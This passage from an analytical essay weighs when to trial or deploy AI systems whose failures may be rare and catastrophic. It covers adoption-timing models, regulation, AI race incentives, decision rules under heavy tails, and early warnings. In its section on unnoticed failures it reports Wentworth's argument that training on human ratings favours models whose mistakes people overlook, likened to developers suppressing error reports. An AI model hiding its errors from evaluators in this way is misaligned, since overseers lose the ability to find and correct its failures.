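The model's least convincing assumption is that one period of full adoption will reveal any harm. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the 40 percent limit for reversible adoption falls to 26 percent, barely above the 25 percent that applies with no learning. One period is similarly unlikely to reveal rare failures, especially when the important unknown is how severe they can be. The model also assumes that damage is proportional to adoption, so a small trial does little harm, but a single use of some AI systems might cause most of the damage.

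### When the deployer does not bear all the harm

So far, whoever chooses the pace has also borne the consequences. Suppose instead that a firm receives all the gains in the two-state example but bears only a third of the losses. A bad system then costs the firm 1 per period, and over $T$ periods a trial brings it an average of

$$\frac{(T-1)(1-r)}{2}.$$

This is positive for any horizon longer than one period unless the firm is certain to be stuck with a bad system. With ten periods and $r$ at one half, the firm gains an average of 2.25, while society as a whole loses 3.25. The firm can therefore judge the evidence correctly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

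In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms in this position adopt too early. In one illustration, the private damage is the square root of the social damage, so a firm bears only half the harm in a sector where a disaster would cost four times its output. With the slower-growing technology, that firm would adopt after about 29 years, while the socially optimal time is about 40. Uses of AI can also spread in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy, so a very dangerous use could be among the first to spread.

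A tax equal to the harm that each sector imposes on others would correct both problems, but the government would need to know that harm for every sector. A single tax rate slows adoption but doesn't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some sandbox policy is always better than no regulation, provided that every firm bears less than the full harm.

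Regulators also tend to know less than the firms they regulate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that learns privately as it scales up a technology and can't reverse what it has developed. The firm always wants to go further than the regulator would with the same information. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, or how fast, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. One such policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, charges nothing more as it scales up, and caps its scale with a *hard quota*.

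Because there is no further charge, the firm is free to respond to bad news. If a firm that is keener than the regulator decides to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*, where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same beliefs, would stop. In the two-state example, the firm bears a third of the losses and continues whenever the system is more likely good than bad. Society should continue only if the chance that the system is good exceeds 75 percent, so any belief between 50 and 75 percent is weak optimism.

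A tax proportional to scale doesn't provide the same protection. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing at first. Then a long enough period without disaster keeps it just willing to continue, while the possible harm to society grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result for society can then be arbitrarily bad. They consider such learning natural when harms are lumpy and extreme, since quiet periods make everyone more confident. Operators of a system with heavy-tailed failures are in much the same position after a run of trials without a large loss.

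In the basic version of this model, the regulator never learns anything, so the quota stays fixed even if the technology turns out to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the quota change as the regulator learns. *Technology Speed Limits* goes further and includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go beyond that level. This *adaptive speed limit* has the best worst-case result whatever the firm learns, and it is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

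A firm that stays below the cap can remain small if bad news arrives. Since the firm is keener to expand than the regulator, it will hold back only when its information makes that option valuable, which also benefits the regulator. The argument would fail if the firm were more cautious than the regulator or less well informed, and a cap can't make an overly cautious firm run a useful trial. In the model, there is also only one firm and it can't reduce its scale, though many AI deployments can be at least partly reversed.

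Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. The knowledge gained is a good argument for having continued, but the absence of significant harm is a weaker one because, as they argued in 2024, periods without serious harm can make people too confident about a technology whose harms are rare and extreme.

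### When a rival may deploy first

A firm that would prefer to wait may still deploy if it expects a competitor to go ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this competitive pressure from two other influences on a racing lab: the harm it imposes on others and how heavily it discounts the future. The distinction matters for policy because a lab that fully cared about its own survival could still race.

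Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the starkest version of the argument. Two sides compete to deploy an advanced AI first. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize $V$, after paying a cost $I$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side $D$, including the side that waited. If the loser gets no share of the prize, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so when

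$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I > -(1-\pi)D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V > \frac{I}{\pi}.$$

Each side faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, so that loss cancels when it compares the two options. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. Each side will want to deploy first if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the *suicide region*. It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the upper figure rises while the lower one stays the same. For both sides together, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 512.5.

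The incentive to deploy first is stronger when each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If each side thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 79 percent, then with the same numbers each will want to deploy first, however small the prize. When a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, lowering its chance by one percentage point is worth 10, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment.

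The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will certainly deploy. If the rival would deploy only with probability $p$, and otherwise nobody would, the prize must exceed 37.5 when $p$ is 90 percent and 137.5 when it is 50 percent, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan defends the assumption by applying the model to the end of a race already underway. That may describe a few final decisions, but it's a poor description of an industry where companies can observe one another and change course for years.

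Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the cost that the catastrophe imposes on each side, with the money set aside in advance. Tan admits that nobody could set aside this much for a global catastrophe, though smaller amounts would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of it, which would remove nearly all the advantage of winning.

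If firms can respond to each other, a large enough danger can deter them from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. The level of capability considered safe rises at a fixed rate, and going beyond it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The only stable outcome is for both firms to race when the risk is low and to hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

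For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 3 percent a year when they race and by 1.5 percent when they hold back to keep pace with safety. Racing adds 1.5 percentage points of growth, so both are better off holding back if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above 1.5 percent. They may still race at somewhat higher risks, because neither gains by slowing down alone. Unlike the firms in this model, real developers of a new system don't know the risk exactly. If they underestimate the risk of a rare disaster, they may race even though holding back would be better for all of them.

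Firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. A lab that can develop a model in secret for some time before deploying it can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking an agreement to go slowly more tempting. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, considers firms that can't restart once they stop. In the paper's model, when the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined.

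With immediate and reliable monitoring, the firms stop at a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster occurs, and if each has too little trust that its rival is rational, this is the only outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, however, somewhat faster detection may not help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. A regulator who slows one company without being able to observe its competitors may therefore change who carries out the next risky deployment more than whether it happens.

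### What a pilot must teach

Firms can also make a limited commitment by running a pilot. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the capability a pilot builds counts only if it carries over to a later, better system. A polished demonstration that works with only one AI model builds little transferable capability. The paper's examples of transferable lessons include how to measure output quality, which exceptions need human judgment, and how people change their behavior when the tool arrives.

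In one numerical example, the firm expects next period's technology to be 1.8 times as capable as today's, and a system installed now would gain a fifth of the improvement. A pilot that costs 0.12 then has a net value of 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for full deployment. If the installed system could gain four fifths of the improvement, full deployment would be best, at 0.358. If the expected improvement is half as large, the pilot loses 0.103 and waiting is better.

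An estimate of how often a model makes a rare error may be useless once the developer replaces the model, but a hospital that has learned to detect errors quickly and hand patients back to the nurse can do the same with the next one. This practice also lowers $r$, the chance of getting stuck with a bad system, so it can make later trials worthwhile.

In this model, the most a pilot can lose is its own cost. To apply the result to a dangerous system, the operator has to add the expected loss from failures during the pilot to that cost. In the first example, the pilot's advantage over waiting is 0.103, so a one in 10,000 chance of a loss about 8,600 times the pilot's cost would cancel it. If the losses have a tail index of 1 or less and nothing limits their size, no finite amount of transferable learning can justify the pilot.

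## How to decide when the worst outcome dominates

An infinite average loss rules out a trial for an operator who decides by *expected value*, which weights each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Economists and philosophers have proposed other rules, partly because one very bad outcome can determine the whole sum. To compare the rules, suppose that a short trial of an AI system has three possible outcomes:

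| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 99% | +10 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.9% | −100 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | −5,000 |

These values include whatever the operator expects to gain later from the evidence. The safe default again counts as 0.

### Expected value and the dismal theorem

The expected value of the trial is

$$0.99(10) - 0.009(100) - 0.001(5{,}000) = 4,$$

so an operator who follows this rule runs it. The answer changes once the catastrophe costs more than 9,000. An operator who can't tell whether it would cost 5,000 or 50,000 therefore gets no clear advice.

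Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this difficulty is common when people have to learn about rare disasters from experience. In his model, people consume one unit today and an uncertain amount $C$ in the distant future. An extra unit of future consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to them, where $\eta$ measures their aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

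Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to add one certain unit to future consumption. If the logarithm of $C$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the answer is

$$\beta \exp\left(-\eta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future. This is finite for any known $s$. But people have to estimate $s$, the spread of possible futures, from a limited number of observations, $n$. Weitzman assumes that before seeing any data they think large values of $s$ unlikely, with a probability that falls as $s^{-k}$. After $n$ observations it falls as $s^{-(n+k)}$, which is faster but still only a power of $s$. The amount people should give up grows exponentially with $s^2$, so its average over all values of $s$ is infinite:

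$$\int^{\infty} e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}\, s^{-(n+k)}\, ds = \infty.$$

This holds however large $n$ is. Weitzman proves a more general version, which doesn't require a normal distribution, and calls it the *dismal theorem*.

Nobody could pay an infinite price, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, at the point where civilization or life ends. The price is then finite, but it depends heavily on how much society values its survival. Suppose $\eta$ is 2 and there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. To remove the risk, society should give up to 83 percent of its current consumption if it values survival at 1,000 times that consumption, or up to 33 percent if it values survival at 100 times.

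If the floor is fixed, enough data will eventually bring the estimate close to the truth, but however much data there is, a low enough floor can make the price as high as one likes. The operator of an AI system therefore can't determine from a trial alone how much weight to give the worst losses. The operator needs some other basis for believing that losses have a limit and for estimating that limit.

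### What the theorem depends on

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that a heavy tail alone isn't enough for the worst outcome to dominate. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below $c$ is proportional to $c^a$ for small $c$, and utility is proportional to $-c^{1-\eta}$. Expected utility is then finite as long as $a > \eta - 1$. When $\eta$ is 2, it stops being finite once the tail index $a$ falls to 1, as in the running example. With greater risk aversion, this happens at thinner tails.

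Nordhaus estimated how heavy real tails are using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated tail index was about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Even with an index of 2.4, expected utility is infinite only if $\eta$ is at least 3.4, well above the 2 that Weitzman uses in his numerical examples. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but the most extreme observations all came from Liberia, and we may learn little from past recessions about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

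Nordhaus's objection to Weitzman's utility function is harder to answer. The function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, and he seems right.

He also points out that the theorem doesn't involve a choice between policies. An asteroid that no policy can stop may make expected utility infinitely negative, but it doesn't affect what anyone should do. Similarly, a catastrophe that is equally likely whether or not the operator runs the trial doesn't count against the trial.

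Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the objection about utility but thinks the objection about policy succeeds only in special cases. If the available policies reduce the risk without making the tail thin enough, expected utility can be infinitely negative under all of them. In one of his climate examples, this happens whenever $\eta$ exceeds 1.5. Expected utility then can't rank the policies in the ordinary way.

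The shape of the tail also depends on what people believe before they see any data. Millner notes that under another standard way of representing ignorance, the probability of a large $s$ falls exponentially instead of as a power. This removes the power-law tail, but the price in the normal case above is still infinite, because $e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}$ grows faster than an exponential shrinks. Making the price finite requires stronger knowledge about $s$ or a floor on utility.

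Millner prefers a utility function with a floor. A sufficiently improbable event then can't reverse a choice between two options, but how improbable it must be depends on the floor. If the worst possible outcome counts as −5 million, a one in a million chance of it lowers the value of the trial by 5, as much as the original catastrophe did. The operator still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which Millner regards as an ethical question that economists have neglected.

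The question is harder when a trial endangers the public. Millner shows that even if every person's utility has a floor, the total for society may not have one, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. A survey that found most people willing to accept a risk might miss this minority.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and that seems the right way to read the theorem. It shows that whether a trial is acceptable may depend on an assumption about the worst case that no amount of trial data can check. It doesn't prove that any particular trial is unacceptable.

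### When refusing is dangerous too

Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He also asked how to compare the heavy tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and said he didn't know the full answer.

Operators of AI systems can have the same problem. Suppose a system finds security flaws in software that hospitals and power grids depend on. Using it might cause a disaster, but not using it leaves flaws for attackers to find. If both options have infinite expected losses, subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful result.

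One way to compare running a trial with refusing it is to cap every loss at some limit, then raise the limit. Suppose the trial has a one in 1,000 chance of a loss with a tail index of 1, while refusing has a one in a million chance of a loss with a tail index of 0.9. Both losses, in dollars, follow Pareto distributions that start at 100. With a limit of one million, the expected loss is about 1 for the trial and 0.002 for refusing. Refusing has the heavier tail, so its expected loss eventually becomes larger, but only after the limit passes $10^{41}$. No real loss could be that large, so the heavier tail is irrelevant to this decision.

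This also shows why an infinite risk on one side of the comparison shouldn't settle the decision. An operator who calls the trial infinitely risky should check whether the same reasoning would make the safe default infinitely risky too.

### The ruin argument

A catastrophe may be an irrecoverable loss, which leaves no later decisions to make. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a loss *ruin* and argue that people shouldn't weigh it against benefits.

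Part of their argument concerns repetition. A 0.1 percent chance of ruin may seem acceptable once, but if it is acceptable once, it will seem acceptable the next time too. Over 1,000 independent trials, the chance of ruin is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs every finite gain.

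In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion about existential risks, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but they can't learn from an error that no one survives. Existential risks therefore require foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

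Bostrom's point is sound, but the repetition argument depends on how many trials there will be. An operator who can be trusted to stop after ten trials runs a total risk of about 1 percent. But the total should include everyone's trials. If a hundred companies each stop after ten, they run 1,000 trials together, and the chance of ruin is 63 percent.

The risk may also fall as people learn. If it starts at 0.1 percent and halves after each trial, the total never exceeds 0.2 percent, however many trials there are. If it falls more slowly, so that the tenth trial is a tenth as risky as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as risky, ruin is certain eventually, but the risk over the first 1,000 trials is only about 0.75 percent. Eventual ruin can therefore be too distant to matter to a decision about a limited program.

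The assumption that trials are independent is also questionable. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a system is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw which causes ruin in one trial out of 100. The first trial carries a risk of 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 trials, the risk is just under 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would be if trials were independent, because a harmless system remains harmless however often people use it. After 100 trials without ruin, the chance that the system is harmless rises to about 96 percent. People can learn this way only if they survive the trials, and the estimate assumes that later trials resemble earlier ones.

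Refusing a trial may also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose that the safe default has a 0.01 percent chance of ruin each year, and that the trial has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin but would lead to a system that halves the yearly chance for a century. The risk over the century is about 1 percent without the trial and about 0.6 percent with it. Someone who followed a rule against ever taking an action that could cause ruin would refuse the trial and face the higher risk.

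Taleb and colleagues reject an argument of this kind for genetically modified crops. They say that using the risk of famine to justify such crops is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that hunger results from bad economic and agricultural policies. This is a good reply if safer remedies exist and people will adopt them, but it doesn't help an operator who has only two options, each with some chance of ruin.

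The claim that ruin is infinitely bad also assumes that humanity's expected future is otherwise infinite. If humanity already had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year for other reasons, its expected future would be 1,000 years. Losing that future would be an enormous but finite harm, and a large enough benefit could justify a small enough chance of it.

### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues present their argument as a version of the *precautionary principle*, which calls for action against a serious danger before science has established it. Versions of the principle differ greatly in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. An operator could accept this and still run a trial with suitable precautions. The later Wingspread Declaration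 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. This could rule out a trial because of the uncertainty the trial is meant to reduce.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the precautionary principle as "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies his criticism to AI. The principle gives no guidance on how much precaution is enough. It also treats regulation as the safe choice, although blocking AI could deprive people of new vaccines and other benefits. Sunstein suspects that the principle appeals to people because they mind losses more than they value equal gains, and because they wrongly assume that natural things are safe.

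This is a strong objection to a general rule against potentially harmful activities. If the triage nurse in the hospital example sometimes misses urgent cases, such a rule would rule out using either the model or the nurse. The objection is weaker against Taleb and colleagues, who apply the principle only to ruin that can spread through a whole system, such as the global economy or ecosystem. They leave local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and say that local failure "serves as information for improvement". Under their rule, a hospital could run a contained trial, but a trial that might release a self-spreading cyberweapon could be forbidden.

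Taleb and colleagues also argue that natural processes have produced trillions of variations without ending life, which is much better evidence of safety than any new technology has. They deny assuming that nature is benign.

Even the restricted rule requires judgment about which harms can spread. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because modified genes can escape and breeding can't undo the change. Weitzman, who was just as concerned about heavy tails, thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, because natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes and the modified plants would probably lose out to wild ones. Both sides appeal to natural selection, but they disagree about whether genetic engineering is similar enough to natural mutation for nature's record to apply. People could disagree in the same way about whether an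 AI system's past record applies to its successor.

Bostrom accepts a weaker version of the principle. People have to act on the risks they perceive at the time, even if a danger later turns out to have been impossible. Some scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts this as a real risk given what they knew. But he warns that stronger versions of the principle, such as those about the burden of proof, can easily become too simplistic.

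### Maximin and limits on probability

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The trial's worst outcome is −5,000 and the safe default's is 0, so maximin rules out the trial. It would do so even if the catastrophe had a one in a trillion chance of happening and success were worth a million. Maximin allows a trial only when the trial's worst outcome is no worse than the default's.

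Maximin makes some sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the gains are small. But it gives odd results when both options could lead to the same catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance under the default and a 0.1 percent chance under the trial, maximin treats the two as equally good.

A regulator might instead set a *limit on the probability of catastrophe*, such as at most a one in 500 chance of losing 1,000 or more. The trial meets this limit but would fail a limit of one in 10,000. This kind of rule is easy to state and suits dangers whose severity nobody can estimate.

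Its weakness is that it ignores how far a loss might exceed the threshold. Under the one in 500 limit, a 0.1 percent chance of losing 5 billion is acceptable, while a 0.3 percent chance of losing 1,001 is not. Weitzman similarly criticizes cutoffs that set small and uncertain probabilities to zero.

The limit also has to cover a whole program of trials. If a limit of one in 1,000 applies to each trial separately, an operator can comply in 1,000 trials and still face a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Checking a strict limit also takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, an operator relying on trials alone would need about 30,000 without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance per trial is below one in 10,000.

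### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. The worst 1 percent of outcomes of the trial consist of the catastrophe, with a probability of 0.1 percent, and the ordinary failure, with a probability of 0.9 percent. Their average loss is

$$\frac{0.001(5{,}000) + 0.009(100)}{0.01} = 590.$$

An operator who can accept a conditional value at risk (CVaR) of up to 600 may run the trial. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 50,000, the CVaR would be 5,090 and the rule would forbid the trial. Unlike a limit on probability, a limit on CVaR reflects how severe the worst losses are.

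The result depends on the share of cases being averaged, though. For the worst 5 percent, the average loss is only 110, because most of those cases are successes. For the worst 0.1 percent, it is 5,000. An operator can therefore make the same trial look quite safe or very dangerous by changing the share, and should choose one before seeing the results.

A limit on CVaR can also forbid very good trials. If success were worth a million instead of 10, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases would still be 590. An operator with a limit of 500 would refuse both trials, although the second has an expected value of almost a million.

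When losses have a heavy tail, CVaR is hard to estimate for the same reason as the average loss, and focusing on the tail doesn't provide more data about it. In the running example, the failures are the worst one in 1,000 uses, so CVaR for that share is the average loss per failure, which depends on the unknown tail index.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that counts every outcome but lets people give more weight to the bad ones. It is called *risk-weighted expected utility*. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. For the trial this gives

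$$-5{,}000 + r(0.999)\times 4{,}900 + r(0.99)\times 110.$$

If $r(p) = p$, the result is the ordinary expected value of 4. A cautious operator might use $r(p) = p^2$, which gives about −2, and so refuse the trial. Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to imagining two independent runs and counting only the worse result, which roughly doubles the weight of a rare catastrophe. The cautious operator would accept the trial if the loss from the catastrophe were less than about 4,000, compared with 9,000 under ordinary expected value.

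This is a reasonable middle position between expected value and maximin, and it doesn't need a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable losses. But the answer can depend on how the operator groups decisions. With $r(p) = p^2$, a set of 1,000 independent trials has a value of about +1,300, because the many gains usually outweigh the few catastrophes. An operator would therefore accept the trials as a set but refuse every one of them if judging each separately. If the catastrophe ended the program, grouping the trials would make them look worse.

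It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should determine $r$. People can decide how cautious to be with their own money, but a developer's choice may create risks for others who would have chosen differently. And the rule doesn't help when the ordinary average loss is infinite, because the average stays infinite when bad outcomes get extra weight.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory for ranking risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up any certain benefit, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large gain. *Timid* theories may pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. *Non-transitive* theories allow someone to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to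 C.

The same problem arises with losses. Most people would consider a 99 percent chance of losing 1,000 worse than a certain loss of 100. This step can be repeated, each time making the loss ten times as large and 1 percent less likely. After 2,100 steps, the chance of any loss is less than one in a billion, but the loss has 2,100 more zeros. If every step makes things worse and the ranking is transitive, this remote chance must be worse than the certain loss of 100.

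In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a more extreme disaster is even worse. An operator who accepts this view cannot dismiss a far-fetched disaster just because it is unlikely. People can also imagine far-fetched disasters that result from refusing to deploy, so the choice may depend on the probabilities they are least able to estimate.

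Expected value, CVaR and Buchak's rule all have this problem when utility has no floor. A floor avoids it, but making a loss ten times as large then hardly matters near the floor. Limits on probability are even more abrupt, because they ignore how far a loss exceeds the threshold.

Companies already have a floor of this sort, because they can't lose more than they own. A company worth $1 billion may treat losses of $10 billion and $10 trillion as the same, although they are very different for everyone else. Some insensitivity to tiny probabilities is probably unavoidable, but the floor should reflect the harm to everyone affected, not just what the operator can pay.

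### Where the rules agree

The table shows what each rule recommends as the size of the worst outcome varies. The probability of that outcome stays at 0.1 percent, and the safe default stays at 0.

| Rule | Worst loss is 100 | Worst loss is 5,000 | Worst loss has an infinite average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Run the trial | Run the trial | Refuse |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
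| At most a 1 in 500 chance of losing 1,000 or more | Run the trial | Run the trial | Run the trial |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at most 600 | Run the trial | Run the trial | Refuse |
| Risk-weighted expected utility with $r(p)=p^2$ | Run the trial | Refuse | Refuse |

Maximin is the only rule that rejects a trial when the possible losses are small. If the average loss is infinite, every rule rejects the trial except the limit on the probability of catastrophe, which ignores the size of the loss. The main dispute is over catastrophes that are rare and very severe but finite. Whether to run the trial in those cases depends on how cautious the operator is and where a regulator sets the limits, so more data won't necessarily settle the dispute.

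If the safe default could also end in catastrophe, the operator has to apply each rule to both options. The two may then rank equally under maximin, and both may exceed a fixed limit. If the possible catastrophes are equally bad, it makes sense to choose the option with the lower total chance of catastrophe and to use ordinary gains and losses only to decide close cases.

Under all of these rules, reducing the worst possible loss never makes a trial less acceptable. So an operator who can reduce that loss without learning less or raising the cost should do so, even before knowing which rule is right.

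## Whether small failures warn of large ones

An operator who can't limit the worst loss may still hope for some warning of it. If a trial reveals small failures, the operator can fix their cause before it leads to a large one. This works only if the small failures come first, somebody notices them, and they share a cause with the large one.

### Which failures come first

In the running example, small failures nearly always come before large ones. With a tail index of 1.1, only about one failure in 158 costs more than 10,000, so the operator has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least ten smaller failures before the first one that large.

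The operator also needs time to act on the warning. A loss above 10,000 occurs about once in 158,000 uses. A hospital that used the system to sort ten patients a day would have one about every 43 years on average, but a chatbot with a million uses a day would have one about every four hours. Wider access leaves less time between the first warning and the first disaster, even if the risk per use stays the same.

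Some mistakes do their full damage the first time they occur. In 2012, Knight Capital was the largest high-frequency trader in US stocks. According to a comment under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on rare failures, a component that generated random orders for testing was accidentally connected to the real market. Staff fixed the problem after about 45 minutes, but by then the company was ruined. Testing was unlikely to catch the error because it came partly from how staff deployed the software.

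A sudden jump in ability can have a similar effect. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that developers would have to get the first system after such a jump right on the first try. Its predecessors may have failed often and harmlessly, but only because they were too weak to do serious damage.

### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. He is mainly interested in those where people fail to see what is going wrong.

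In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive sees fewer problems and fixes fewer of them.

Wentworth believes that training a model on human ratings has the same effect. It removes some of the mistakes that people notice, but it also favors mistakes that people tend to overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to find. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That seems too strong, since any fix judged by appearances carries the same risk. A hospital that judged its triage model by the number of complaints could make the same mistake without retraining the model.

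People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. A trial would succeed, because the danger appears only after many people have the plans and one of them works out how to make the bomb.

Other harms take too long to appear in a laboratory test. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but exposing the damage it did to people would have required a large-scale test lasting decades, which is in effect what its public use became.

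Wentworth considers the objection that organizations routinely hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century technology. This is a fair answer about extinction, but organizations may still have learned a good deal about preventing smaller disasters. Feedback is also a matter of degree. A team that suspects silent errors can check a random sample of cases by hand, and a team that expects slow harm can follow early users for years. An operator should therefore ask what share of failures the trial's monitoring would catch, and how soon.

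For AI in general, the evidence is not encouraging. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving driverless cars in a database built from news reports and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They also warn that such databases underrepresent minor events, the ones that would have to serve as warnings. Companies have better records of their own systems, but outsiders usually can't see them.

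### Whether small and large failures share a cause

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a fire insurer that investigates every big fire and finds a way to prevent that kind of fire in future. Claims of around $5 million, which used to come once a year, almost disappear. After a few decades, the $25 million claims that used to come once a decade almost disappear too. But the largest fires have different causes, so the company has done nothing to prevent them, and it has also lost most of its "warning bells".

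The essay puts the insurer's expected profit at minus infinity, both before and after these improvements. But the frequencies it gives imply a tail index of about 1.5, and therefore a finite average loss. One commenter adds that an insurer's liability has an upper limit. Still, the essay's main point doesn't depend on the average being infinite.

Suppose the operator in the running example removes the causes of just the smallest 95 percent of failures. This eliminates 78 percent of the expected cost of failures if the tail index is 2, but only 24 percent if it is 1.1. In both cases the system now fails once in 20,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, but with an index of 1.1 the average failure costs about 17,000 instead of 1,100.

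These repairs are still worth making. At an index of 1.1, they turn an average loss of 0.1 per use into a gain of about 0.16. But the operator may overrate them. They raise the chance that a trial of 1,000 uses has no failures from 37 percent to 95 percent, so the system looks almost perfect even though three quarters of the expected cost remains.

Another commenter asks how preventing small fires could remove any warning of large ones if their causes are unrelated. This is a good objection to the insurance story, but an operator who prevents small failures can still lose a more general kind of warning. Small failures help the operator estimate the tail index if small and large losses follow the same pattern, and they remind staff that the system can fail.

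The essay's other argument concerns combinations. Suppose that a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and that some failures occur only when a particular six of them interact. The essay counts $100^6$, or a trillion, places where such problems could arise. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times over, in different orders and with repeats. The number of distinct sets is

$$\binom{100}{6} = 1{,}192{,}052{,}400,$$

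or about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one by one. If every set were equally likely to cause a failure, engineers who fixed 10,000 of them would prevent less than a thousandth of one percent of these failures.

The combinations that cause failures are very unlikely to be equally common, though. Suppose that the second most common combination causes half as many failures as the most common one, the third a third as many, and so on. Fixing the 10,000 most common would then prevent 46 percent of the failures. This helps explain a commenter's observation that large software companies can do well by releasing imperfect products and repairing them. The essay's apparent author replies that these products don't have to be very reliable, and that the companies would have gone out of business if one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

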